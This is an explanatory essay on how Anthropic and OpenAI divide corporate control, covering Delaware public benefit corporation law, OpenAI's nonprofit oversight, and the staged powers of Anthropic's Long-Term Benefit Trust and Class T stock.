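# How AI developers divide control: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and other checks on company power

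## How power in a company is normally divided, and why AI developers divide it differently

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who controls a company: who chooses its leaders, what those leaders may do and who can remove them. In most companies, investors ultimately hold that control. Two of the largest developers of advanced AI divide it differently. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company appoints four of the seven directors, while the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, and a committee of that foundation can halt the release of a model. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at each company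 "actually gets to say no" when commercial and safety interests conflict.

### The ordinary chain of control

A company raises money by selling shares, also called stock, and the people and funds that hold the shares are its stockholders. Anthropic and many other large American firms have their legal home in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a board of directors, not the stockholders, in charge of the business. Stockholders elect the directors at an annual meeting. By default, the law gives each share one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. The board hires the chief executive, who runs the company through its managers. The board can also fire the chief executive, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Stockholders cannot give orders, however, and Open Casebook,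 a free collection of law-school materials, describes whatever oversight they have as "attenuated".

Directors may not use their position as they please. They owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully on behalf of someone else, in this case the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own short guide, explains both halves. Loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's, or to break the law for the sake of profit. Care obliges them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what managers give them. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that unconflicted directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly, and only gross negligence counts as a lapse of care. (Anthropic and OpenAI are both public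 benefit corporations, a form in which directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.)

Founders and their lawyers can rewrite much of this in the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state. A charter may create several classes of stock, and under the Delaware Code a class can carry full votes, limited votes or none. It may also give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Technology founders have used this freedom for years. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* notes that founders at Facebook and Google received shares with ten votes each, while the public got shares with one vote or none. A founder who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, at ten votes each, casts 100 votes against 90 for everybody else. Anthropic has put this old legal tool to a new use by giving its trustees their power through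 a special class of stock.

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also set rules for the boards of companies they list. The main ones, according to *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) by the law firm Weil, are that a majority of directors must be independent and that independent directors must handle the audit, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. The exchanges make an exception for controlled companies, which Nasdaq (2009) defines as those where an individual, a group or another company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. The New York exchange uses the same threshold. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains that a controlled company may opt out of the independence standards for the board and the rules on its pay and nominating committees, but must still have an independent audit committee.

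The exchanges define "independent" narrowly, to mean independent of management. The definition excludes recent employees and anyone who has received more than $120,000 from the company in a year for anything other than board service. It doesn't exclude people who own a great deal of the company's stock, so a director who satisfies every exchange rule can still stand to make a fortune from a risky product.

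### What the constitutional analogy gets right and wrong

People who discuss these structures borrow terms from constitutional thought. Separation of powers means that different bodies make the law, carry it out and judge disputes under it. Checks and balances also give each body some means of obstructing the others. Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that anyone with power "is apt to abuse it", and that the only cure was that "power should be a check to power". He thought there was no liberty if one person or body held all three powers.

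Forty years later, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States, James Madison discussed how to keep powers separate in practice once a constitution has separated them on paper. He argued that each department of government needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other departments, and should not depend on those departments for their pay. Office-holders also need a legal means of resisting encroachment and a personal motive to use it. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He thought the same policy could be found throughout human affairs, "private as well as public", so he would not have found it strange to apply it to a firm.

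Much of the reasoning about dividing power in a state also applies to a company. A board whose members owe their seats and fees to the chief executive cannot act independently, whatever the charter provides. Companies and republics are also historically related. González-Ricoy (2021), in *Little Republics*, a philosophical study of authority inside firms, notes that the English East India Company and modern constitutional republics both took the medieval chartered town as their model.

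The analogy with government fails because the people a company affects don't elect its leaders. Madison called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and the rest of his design "auxiliary precautions". A company has only the auxiliary part. Votes come with shares, so people who live with the consequences of its products have no vote unless they buy some. A company also has no court of its own. In Delaware, contested corporate elections and disputes over access to company records go to the Court of Chancery, a state court. Its judges are not appointed by the company's managers, which is a real strength, but they can rule only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case, and under the business judgment rule they usually don't review whether a decision was wise.

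González-Ricoy examines four differences that critics raise against comparing firms to states. Only states can use physical force. Citizens are born into a state and find it very hard to leave, whereas employees choose to join a firm and can quit. A state's commands cover far more of life. And a state has final authority, while a firm operates under the state's law. He concludes that none of these differences defeats the case for holding corporate authority to standards comparable with those of a legitimate state, but he is writing about employees. With an AI developer, most of the people at risk are outside the firm. The argument that people can leave is much weaker for them, because an engineer can resign and an investor can sell, but the public has no comparable way to withdraw from the effects of a dangerous model.

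People can also defeat a check on a company's power by leaving or threatening to leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Citizens seldom have that kind of leverage over the officials who oversee their government.

### Two problems that pull against each other

The special structures address two dangers. One is that investors may gain from risks that other people bear. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $100 billion can release a model with a 99% chance of adding $20 billion to its value and a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to outsiders. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders are not ordinarily liable for the company's debts, so the most they can lose is the $100 billion. Their expected gain is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100, or $18.8 billion,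 so directors who think only of stockholders' returns would approve the release. For stockholders and outsiders together, the expected result is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 5,000, a loss of $30.2 billion.

External law normally narrows this gap by forbidding the worst risks or making the company pay for them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains why the company set up its body of trustees, rests on the claim that law and social norms had not caught up with AI. It argues that the more a company affects people who have no contract with it, the less ordinary governance can be expected to protect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the same reason. The three were outside counsel on the design, so they are hardly neutral about its merits, but the arithmetic above does not depend on their good faith.

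Anthropic adds that in most day-to-day decisions the public good and commercial success do not conflict. That seems right, and it suggests that the conflicts arise in a small number of decisions with very high stakes, where the pressure to go ahead is also greatest. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. The paper argues that investing capital on that scale is a bet on moving fast.

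The other danger is that a handful of executives may come to control a very powerful technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI hazards, counts five companies in control of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, though that number is debatable. The survey predicts that their lead will grow, because more users supply more data and more data makes better models. Company law concentrates control further, because each company's board delegates decisions to the chief executive. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's safety policy gives Altman or a designated alternative the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release, though the foundation's committee can still intervene.

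Reducing either danger can increase the other. Founder control is the clearest example. A founder with most of the votes can indefinitely ignore investors who push for a reckless release. But that majority also stops investors, the only other people who could replace the board that supervises the founder, from doing so. Giving investors the majority would make the founder removable, but by people who stand to profit from the release. Founder control therefore protects the public only as long as the founder's judgment and motives stay good, and Montesquieu argued that people with power tend to abuse it.

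This is the appeal of a mission guardian, a person or body that investors don't choose and that has the power to put the company's mission ahead of their returns. In principle, a guardian can restrain both investors and executives, but someone has to choose the guardian. Anthropic picked the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the trustees now choose their successors. Madison called self-appointed authority "at best" a "precarious security" for the weak, because a power that depends on nobody may side with either party or turn on both. He was also wary of an absolute veto, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

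Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Madison's method was meant to avoid relying on character. The Trust's designers hedged by letting a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this "a kind of failsafe". It protects the stockholders, but it also brings back some of the danger to the public that the trustees were meant to remove.

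### Five questions for testing any check

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the practical ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping still matters. Under this definition, those people must face consequences if they fail to do so, and they need information, authority, independence and time. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Their conditions, together with Madison's concern about who appoints whom, lead to five questions to ask about any arrangement.

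1. Who may act? Look for a named person or body that can stop something, and not merely advise against it.
2. On which decisions? A power to choose directors once a year is not a power over next week's release.
3. With what information? It matters who supplies it and whether it comes in time.
4. At what cost to themselves? People who lose money, a job or friends by saying no will say it less often, and so will people who lose nothing by staying silent.
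5. Who can remove them?

In an ordinary listed company with nine directors, one vote per share and no dominant stockholder, either the chief executive or the board can stop the release of a product that some of the company's engineers think is dangerous. Under the default rules, five directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can be enough. Stockholders cannot stop the release. They can only change the board, and if the charter staggers the directors' terms over three years, they may need two annual meetings to replace a majority.

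The board has authority over almost the whole business, but in practice it decides only the matters that reach it. The law requires directors, and often stockholders, to approve certain large transactions, such as mergers. It has no general rule that a risky product must go before the board, so a chief executive who considers a product's release routine may never put it on the agenda.

Directors have much better access to company information than investors do. Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and if the company objects, it must prove that the purpose is improper. A stockholder must make a sworn demand and show a proper purpose, and generally receives only a fixed list of formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, which the company may partly redact. If the company does not reply, the stockholder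 must wait five business days before going to court, and the product may be on sale by then. The directors' advantage is smaller than it looks, however, because the Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. A board can therefore meet its legal duties while knowing only what the chief executive's staff chose to tell it.

Directors and stockholders have more incentive to allow a profitable release than to oppose it. A director who blocks one annoys colleagues and may lose the seat. A director who approves it faces little personal risk, because the business judgment rule covers honest mistakes and the charter may rule out personal damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. For a stockholder, a campaign against the board is expensive, and every other stockholder shares the benefits. Selling the shares is easier but does not change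 the product.

In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss the chief executive, the stockholders can dismiss the board, and nobody can dismiss the stockholders. These rules are meant to protect investors from bad managers, and they do so reasonably well. They don't require anyone to give a board seat to the people the product would hurt. If the chief executive is also a founder with more than half of the votes, investors are less protected too, because the board is supposed to supervise someone who can replace it.

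## The legal duty of a public benefit corporation

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may spend money on customers, staff or the public as long as they can connect the spending to an eventual benefit for stockholders. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to be public benefit corporations, whose directors do not have to make that connection. It is much less clear whether this legal form also requires directors to do anything for the public.

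### The ordinary rule in eBay v. Newmark

The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the ordinary rule in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising website craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company and charged for very few of its advertisements. eBay bought 28.4% of the stock in 2004 and later competed with craigslist through its own site. In January 2008 the two men retaliated with three measures. They staggered the directors' terms, so eBay could no longer elect a director alone. They issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9%. They also adopted a "poison pill", a plan to issue almost free shares if any outsider acquired 15% of the company, which in practice stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block.

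Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. In his opinion, published in full by the Delaware Courts, the judge admired their wish to serve communities but ruled against them. They had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken millions of dollars from eBay, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He cancelled the pill and the share issue but let the staggered board stand, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

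The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. The judge did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he noted that the two men could preserve its culture as long as they held a majority. He also accepted that courts will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts or higher wages will eventually pay off for stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they openly rejected the goal of making money for stockholders, and partly because courts examine a poison pill more closely than an ordinary business decision. So the board of an AI developer that is an ordinary corporation could delay a risky model and explain that a disaster would ruin the company. Its legal position would be weaker if it admitted that the delay would cost stockholders money they would never recover.

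### What the statute requires of directors

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a good effect, or a reduction in bad effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The benefit can be artistic, religious, scientific or technological, among other kinds, so almost any worthy aim qualifies.

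Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. It sets no weights or order of priority. For an AI developer, the affected people could plausibly include its users, workers whose jobs its products replace, and anyone a misused model might harm. These groups' interests conflict with one another and with those of investors.

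The same section protects directors who do the balancing. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". To win, a stockholder must therefore show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have made the decision. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with a fortune in shares can still be "disinterested" when weighing profit against safety. Unless the charter provides otherwise, an unconflicted director who balances badly has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. A charter's waiver of damages for carelessness can therefore cover that director too, so a stockholder might persuade a court to block a decision but recover no damages from the directors who made it.

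Section 366 also requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure them, facts about the company's progress, and an assessment of how well it did. The board chooses the objectives and standards and assesses the result itself. The statute does not require publication or an outside check, though a company's charter or bylaws may. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company and well-known benefit corporation. He told Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, that the form leaves managers wide discretion in how they "self-report to shareholders" and can lead to greenwashing. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter and requires it to publish a report on its mission every year.

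### Who can sue, and how many shares it takes

Section 367 restricts lawsuits over the balancing duty to stockholders with a minimum stake. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. According to Open Casebook, an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The owner of a single share can bring one over disloyalty, so Delaware has made the balancing duty harder to enforce than the conventional duties.

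Anthropic's stock market listing greatly lowered the threshold for suing. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported an offer price of $83 a share in November 2026 and a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, a stake that only a very large investor could hold. The $2 million alternative is 15,000 times smaller and equals 24,097 shares at the offer price. Plaintiffs may pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each, worth $8,300 per person, could meet it. The number of shares required depends on the market price on the day the plaintiffs file, and would be 20,000 at $100 a share or 40,000 at $50.

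A charity or a group of worried customers could therefore buy enough shares to sue, which was not realistic before the listing. The usual conditions for derivative suits still apply, including the rule in section 327 that the plaintiff must already have held stock when the disputed decision took place. Someone who buys shares the day after a dangerous release is too late to bring a derivative suit about it. An investor with $2 million in shares could also sue, arguing that the board had been too cautious, because stockholders' returns are one of the three things that directors must balance.

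People without shares have no such claim, even if the charter names them as beneficiaries. Under Section 365, a person's interest in the public benefit does not create a duty to that person, and neither does being affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose concerns all of humanity, but almost no one has standing to enforce it. Injured people can still sue under other laws. Fortune (2026) mentions several wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, which allege that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. But these suits begin after someone has died, and a duty to weigh the public's interests is most useful before a release.

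Latsonas suggests that Delaware's attorney general could enforce a benefit corporation's duty on the public's behalf. In a May 2025 letter to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued instead that attorneys general have no direct authority over a benefit corporation's board when it prefers profit to purpose, unless it commits a crime. The signatories included a former OpenAI employee, several lawyers and Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on benefit corporations. The letter's view fits the text of section 367 better, because that section lets only stockholders sue to enforce the board's duty to balance profit and purpose. The two attorneys general's power over OpenAI comes from their supervision of its nonprofit parent.

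### The purposes of Anthropic and OpenAI

The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company filed for its stock market listing. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

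Anthropic's clause describes a way of working, so a judge could at least ask whether a particular release was responsible. But developing advanced AI is part of the stated benefit, and a board that stopped development altogether would have trouble claiming to pursue that benefit. OpenAI's clause describes an outcome but not how to reach it. A director who trusts OpenAI more than its rivals may think moving fast serves the mission, while another director may think delay serves it better. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged the company to use its charter to set out in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and benefit everyone.

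OpenAI's charter replaces the three-way balance with a stricter rule for safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state accepted OpenAI's restructuring, requires a clause under which directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025). Anthropic's filing describes only the three-way balance.

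If OpenAI's board is deciding whether to release a model that could help criminals break into computer networks, it is not allowed to count investors' lost profits as a reason to go ahead. A director could still argue that the mission needs the money. If the board is deciding whether to lobby against a safety bill, it can probably consider investors' profits. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the clause a critical requirement and regretted that it did not explicitly extend to matters such as lobbying.

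The boundary between the two kinds of decision is uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security". For example, the amount of computing power set aside for safety research could be a security issue or a budget issue. OpenAI's own people currently decide which it is, and their decision determines whether directors may consider investors' interests.

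The wording of the OpenAI Charter can also mislead readers. It declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but it is a statement of principles, separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. One of the Charter's best-known promises is to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. That promise is not in the certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally, according to the group's 2025 statement.

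### Permission without compulsion

In the earlier hypothetical, a release would probably enrich investors but carry a 1% chance of catastrophic damage to outsiders. The board of a benefit corporation may refuse the release and write in its minutes that it is giving up profit for the public's sake. The law probably also allows the board to approve it. If the directors studied the risk and had no conflict of interest, a plaintiff would have to convince a judge that no sensible person would accept those odds, even though some would.

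This is why Not For Private Gain's letter described the duty as "toothless in practice". *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a standard criticism of companies that try to put a mission above profit: the people in charge of the mission will give way, because the company needs investors' money and has to keep its founders and equity-paid employees happy. Anthropic has observed that the main accountability mechanisms in corporate law all push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. A benefit corporation's stockholders keep the rights to elect, remove and sue directors unless the charter gives those rights to others. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status, as Elon Musk's xAI has done.

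Courts have done almost nothing to settle what the duty means. According to the May 2025 letter, no reported case in more than a decade had enforced a Delaware benefit corporation's public purpose. Latsonas wrote in August 2026 that the state's courts had still not defined what the balance requires. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost before a federal jury in May 2026, was about OpenAI's original commitments as a nonprofit rather than this duty. The lack of enforcement is weak evidence that boards have balanced competing interests well, since few people can sue and a plaintiff who wins might get no damages.

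Anthropic argues that this legal permission matters when investors put pressure on the board. Brian Israel of Anthropic told TIME that shareholders would find it harder to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. That seems right, though the gain is smaller than it sounds, because the business judgment rule already protects most decisions in ordinary companies. The form helps most when a court is looking closely and the board's real reason is the public good, as it was for craigslist's directors. Directors of a benefit corporation can state that reason openly instead of inventing a story about long-term profits, and their lawyers have a better answer when an investor threatens to sue.

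Permission is useful only to directors who want to use it, so much depends on who appoints them. But the appointer can't change the directors' legal duty. As the letter's signatories noted, directors chosen by OpenAI's nonprofit must balance the same three interests as directors chosen by investors. If the nonprofit fired directors for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty. The signatories therefore asked for a charter that put the mission first, and OpenAI's safety and security clause gave them part of what they wanted.

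### Goldblatt's argument that OpenAI used the form in reverse

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a different objection in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract appears on LexBlog. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for profit-making companies that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI used it to make profit a legitimate aim. Until October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm was a limited liability company whose operating agreement placed the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

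Goldblatt argues that three parts of the statute don't work as intended as a result. The protection for directors now shields a board that sacrifices the mission for profit, though it was meant to shield boards that do the opposite. The rule that lets a charter excuse careless directors from damages covers the decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police. And a court has no benchmark for judging how directors balance profit, now a legitimate aim, against a mission as broad as OpenAI's.

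The first point is persuasive for most of OpenAI's business. A director who put revenue ahead of the mission would have breached the old operating agreement, but can now describe the same choice as balancing interests. The point is less persuasive for safety and security, where the charter still puts the mission first, provided that someone classifies the decision as a safety or security matter. Goldblatt also claims that even a stricter statute would not cover the largest risks: commercial pressure that builds without reaching a formal checkpoint, an executive who acts without consulting anyone, and a government that a company cannot refuse.

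Goldblatt uses the confrontation between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in February 2026 as a test. Anthropic resisted the government's demands at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. He attributes Anthropic's resistance to its leadership's conviction. One episode cannot establish that, because the two companies differed in many other ways. But both were public benefit corporations at the time, so that legal form cannot explain why only one of them visibly resisted.

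## How the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to elect Anthropic's board

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public ahead of investors, but investors normally still elect them. Anthropic's founders planned to change that almost from the start. Designing the Long-Term Benefit Trust took about two years, and nearly three more passed before directors chosen by its trustees made up a majority of the board.

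### From a committee to a class of stock

The investment documents for Anthropic's Series A, its first major fundraising round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect directors. According to Anthropic, the committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, so the company used the time to improve the legal structure, consider candidates and have law professors and practising lawyers look for weaknesses.

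In May 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust may hold. This made the arrangement more secure, because the parties to an investment agreement can rewrite it among themselves, while rights attached to a class of stock are part of the charter and bind everyone who buys shares later. Anthropic also created a board seat for Series C and later investors, so they were sure of one director even as the trustees' share of the board grew.

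In Anthropic's view, becoming a benefit corporation let directors consider the public but left them answerable only to stockholders. Anthropic intended the Trust to supply the missing accountability in rare, extreme situations. For example, trustees could give the company's leaders reason to test new models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models against hackers working for a foreign state, even if a rival then reached the market first. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

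Morley and colleagues also give a financial reason. The founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors profit. This helps explain why they did not simply hand the company to a charity. The belief also suits the company's commercial interests, because it allows almost any commercial success to count as progress on safety.

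### How a Delaware purpose trust works

In an ordinary trust, one person gives property to another, the trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for somebody else's benefit. For example, a parent might leave shares to a bank on trust for a child. The bank owns and votes the shares, but the child benefits from them and can sue the bank for misusing them. Courts traditionally refused to recognise most trusts that had no such beneficiary, because nobody could enforce the trustee's duties. The main exception was charitable trusts, which the state's attorney general enforces on the public's behalf.

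Delaware also allows purpose trusts, in which the trustees pursue a stated aim instead of serving particular people. Morley and colleagues explain that in Anthropic's trust, the trustees hold the Class T stock and therefore vote it. The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. A Delaware trust company serves alongside them as "administrative trustee", with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

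The Trust's purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Their task therefore covers more than safety, and electing four directors pledged to shut the company down would be hard to reconcile with that task.

The trust's statement of purpose mentions humanity, but no person is a beneficiary in the usual sense. Class T stock earns no income for the trustees to pay out, and nobody can demand that they vote it a particular way on the grounds of being human. The trust agreement instead gives the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

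So the people who can sue the trustees are largely the people the trustees are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, prompted some discussion of whether this was a loophole. One commenter relayed an outsider's view, which the commenter had not verified, that the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. This is plausible, because somebody has to be able to enforce a trust, but it does not explain why the designers chose only the company and its investors. Investors have much more reason to sue trustees who neglect profit than trustees who neglect safety.

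### How the right grew with time and money

The trustees gained their full power in stages. Anthropic's board had five seats in 2023, and the trustees could elect one director at first, then two, then three. Each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised.

In the last step, the trustees would gain the power to elect a majority of the board. According to a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter set this for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

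Anthropic gave two reasons for the gradual approach. The Trust was an experiment, and a slow start left time to correct mistakes. The company also supposed that a young firm works best with few people involved in its decisions, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on the Trust's power growing as quickly as the company, and Anthropic grew very fast. The trustees' appointees first made up a majority of the board in April 2026. A month later, investors valued the company at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

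The trustees could probably have had a majority sooner. According to the same comment that quotes the formula, Anthropic had raised a total of $13.7 billion by November 2024, more than twice the threshold. If the board had made its determination by the end of that month, the trustees would have had the right to a majority by the end of July 2025, more than eight months before they had one. The trustees may have been slow to use the right, or the board may have been slow to make its determination or may not have counted all of that money. The wording leaves room for delay because the eight months run from the board's determination, not from the day the money arrives.

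### Who has filled the seats

The board had grown to seven seats by the time the trustees had their majority, so they needed four. The table shows the seats shortly before the listing, based on the account of the charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a blogger called loops (2026).

| Who elected the seat | Director | Joined | Status on 7 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Before May 2024 | Serving |
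| Common stockholders | Daniela Amodei, president | Before May 2024 | Serving |
| Preferred stockholders (investors) | Yasmin Razavi, Spark Capital | Before May 2024 | Serving |
| The Trust | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned 22 May 2026; seat vacant |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Serving |
| The Trust, by inference | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | 13 February 2026 | Serving |
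| The Trust | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | Serving |

It is unclear whether the Trust appointed Liddell. Anthropic said the Trust appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but its announcement about Liddell did not say who had chosen him. When Narasimhan joined, the company said that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority, which required a fourth Trust appointee. By elimination, loops concludes that the fourth was Liddell, since the common stockholders' two seats and the investors' one seat were already filled. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thinks Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

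Neither loops nor Kingston cites a company statement on this point. The reading by loops is simpler because it does not assume the trustees used one of their seats on a co-founder. If Kingston is right, the majority announced in April was much weaker than it sounded, because one of its four members was the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

The full majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. loops suggests that this was presumably because of a conflict of interest. On either view of Liddell's seat, the resignation left three Trust-appointed directors and three others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote on a question that split the board along those lines.

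The seat was still empty on 7 October, four and a half months later, and loops urged the trustees to fill it. No new director appears in Anthropic's *Announcements* between its public filing for a stock market listing on 26 October and the start of its investor presentations on 10 November. The trustees therefore lacked a working majority for much of the period in which Anthropic prepared to go public, although they had the power to fill the seat themselves. They may have had trouble finding someone, because an experienced technology executive is quite likely to work for one of Anthropic's customers or competitors. The trust was also short of trustees for part of that time.

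According to loops, earlier versions of the charter reserved certain decisions, listed in a secret agreement, for approval by either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. The Trust's directors could not have reached 61% alone, because three directors out of five make 60% and four out of seven make 57%. The charter no longer contained that provision by October 2026, though loops thinks a separate agreement with investors probably still gave their director some powers.

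The trustees may also have had less freedom in choosing directors than the charter suggests. In the charter, loops noticed references to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust had apparently joined, and suggested that it might have committed the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. The agreement was not public at the time. Companies often end such agreements when they list their shares, so it may no longer matter.

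### What Class T stock can do after the listing

Anthropic's ordinary shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By then the Trust held only one share, because Anthropic had combined its 1,000 shares into one on 17 September (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). This did not change the trustees' power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the share class as a whole.

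According to Anthropic's filing, the holder of that one share can generally elect and remove the "Class T directors", who must make up a majority of the board's authorised seats, or four on a board of seven. This guarantees the trustees a majority of the seats, but their appointees are a majority of the sitting directors only if the trustees keep those seats filled.

The trustees cannot use the share to vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, such as a proposal from an investor. They also have no say in electing the other three directors, who are chosen by the co-founders through their Class F share and by the public through its Class A shares. Class T stock carries no economic rights, so it pays no dividends and would bring the Trust nothing if someone bought the company. Morley and colleagues noted that in 2023 it still carried a very small financial claim. Owning the share does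 not give the trustees authority to manage the company, so they cannot hire a chief executive, sign a contract or cancel the release of a model.

The charter also entitled the trustees, at least before the listing, to advance notice of certain major steps. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one example. Another was a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes, for which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a notice period of five calendar days. The right to notice did not include a veto, but the trustees would have had five days to persuade their directors to act or to replace those directors.

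Class T stock does not expire, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees.

Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, the company qualifies for Nasdaq's controlled-company exemption. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic was using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq would normally reserve that committee for independent directors, so an arrangement intended to make the board more independent has had an awkward side effect. The trustees still elect their own four directors.

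### Why the power to elect is indirect

The Trust can stop company decisions only through the directors it elects. The summary above Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says simply that the Trust can stop them. All seven of Anthropic's directors owe the same duties to the company and its stockholders, whoever chose them. If the trustees told their four directors to block a release, the law would still require each director to study the question and reach an independent judgment, rather than vote no simply because the trustees said so.

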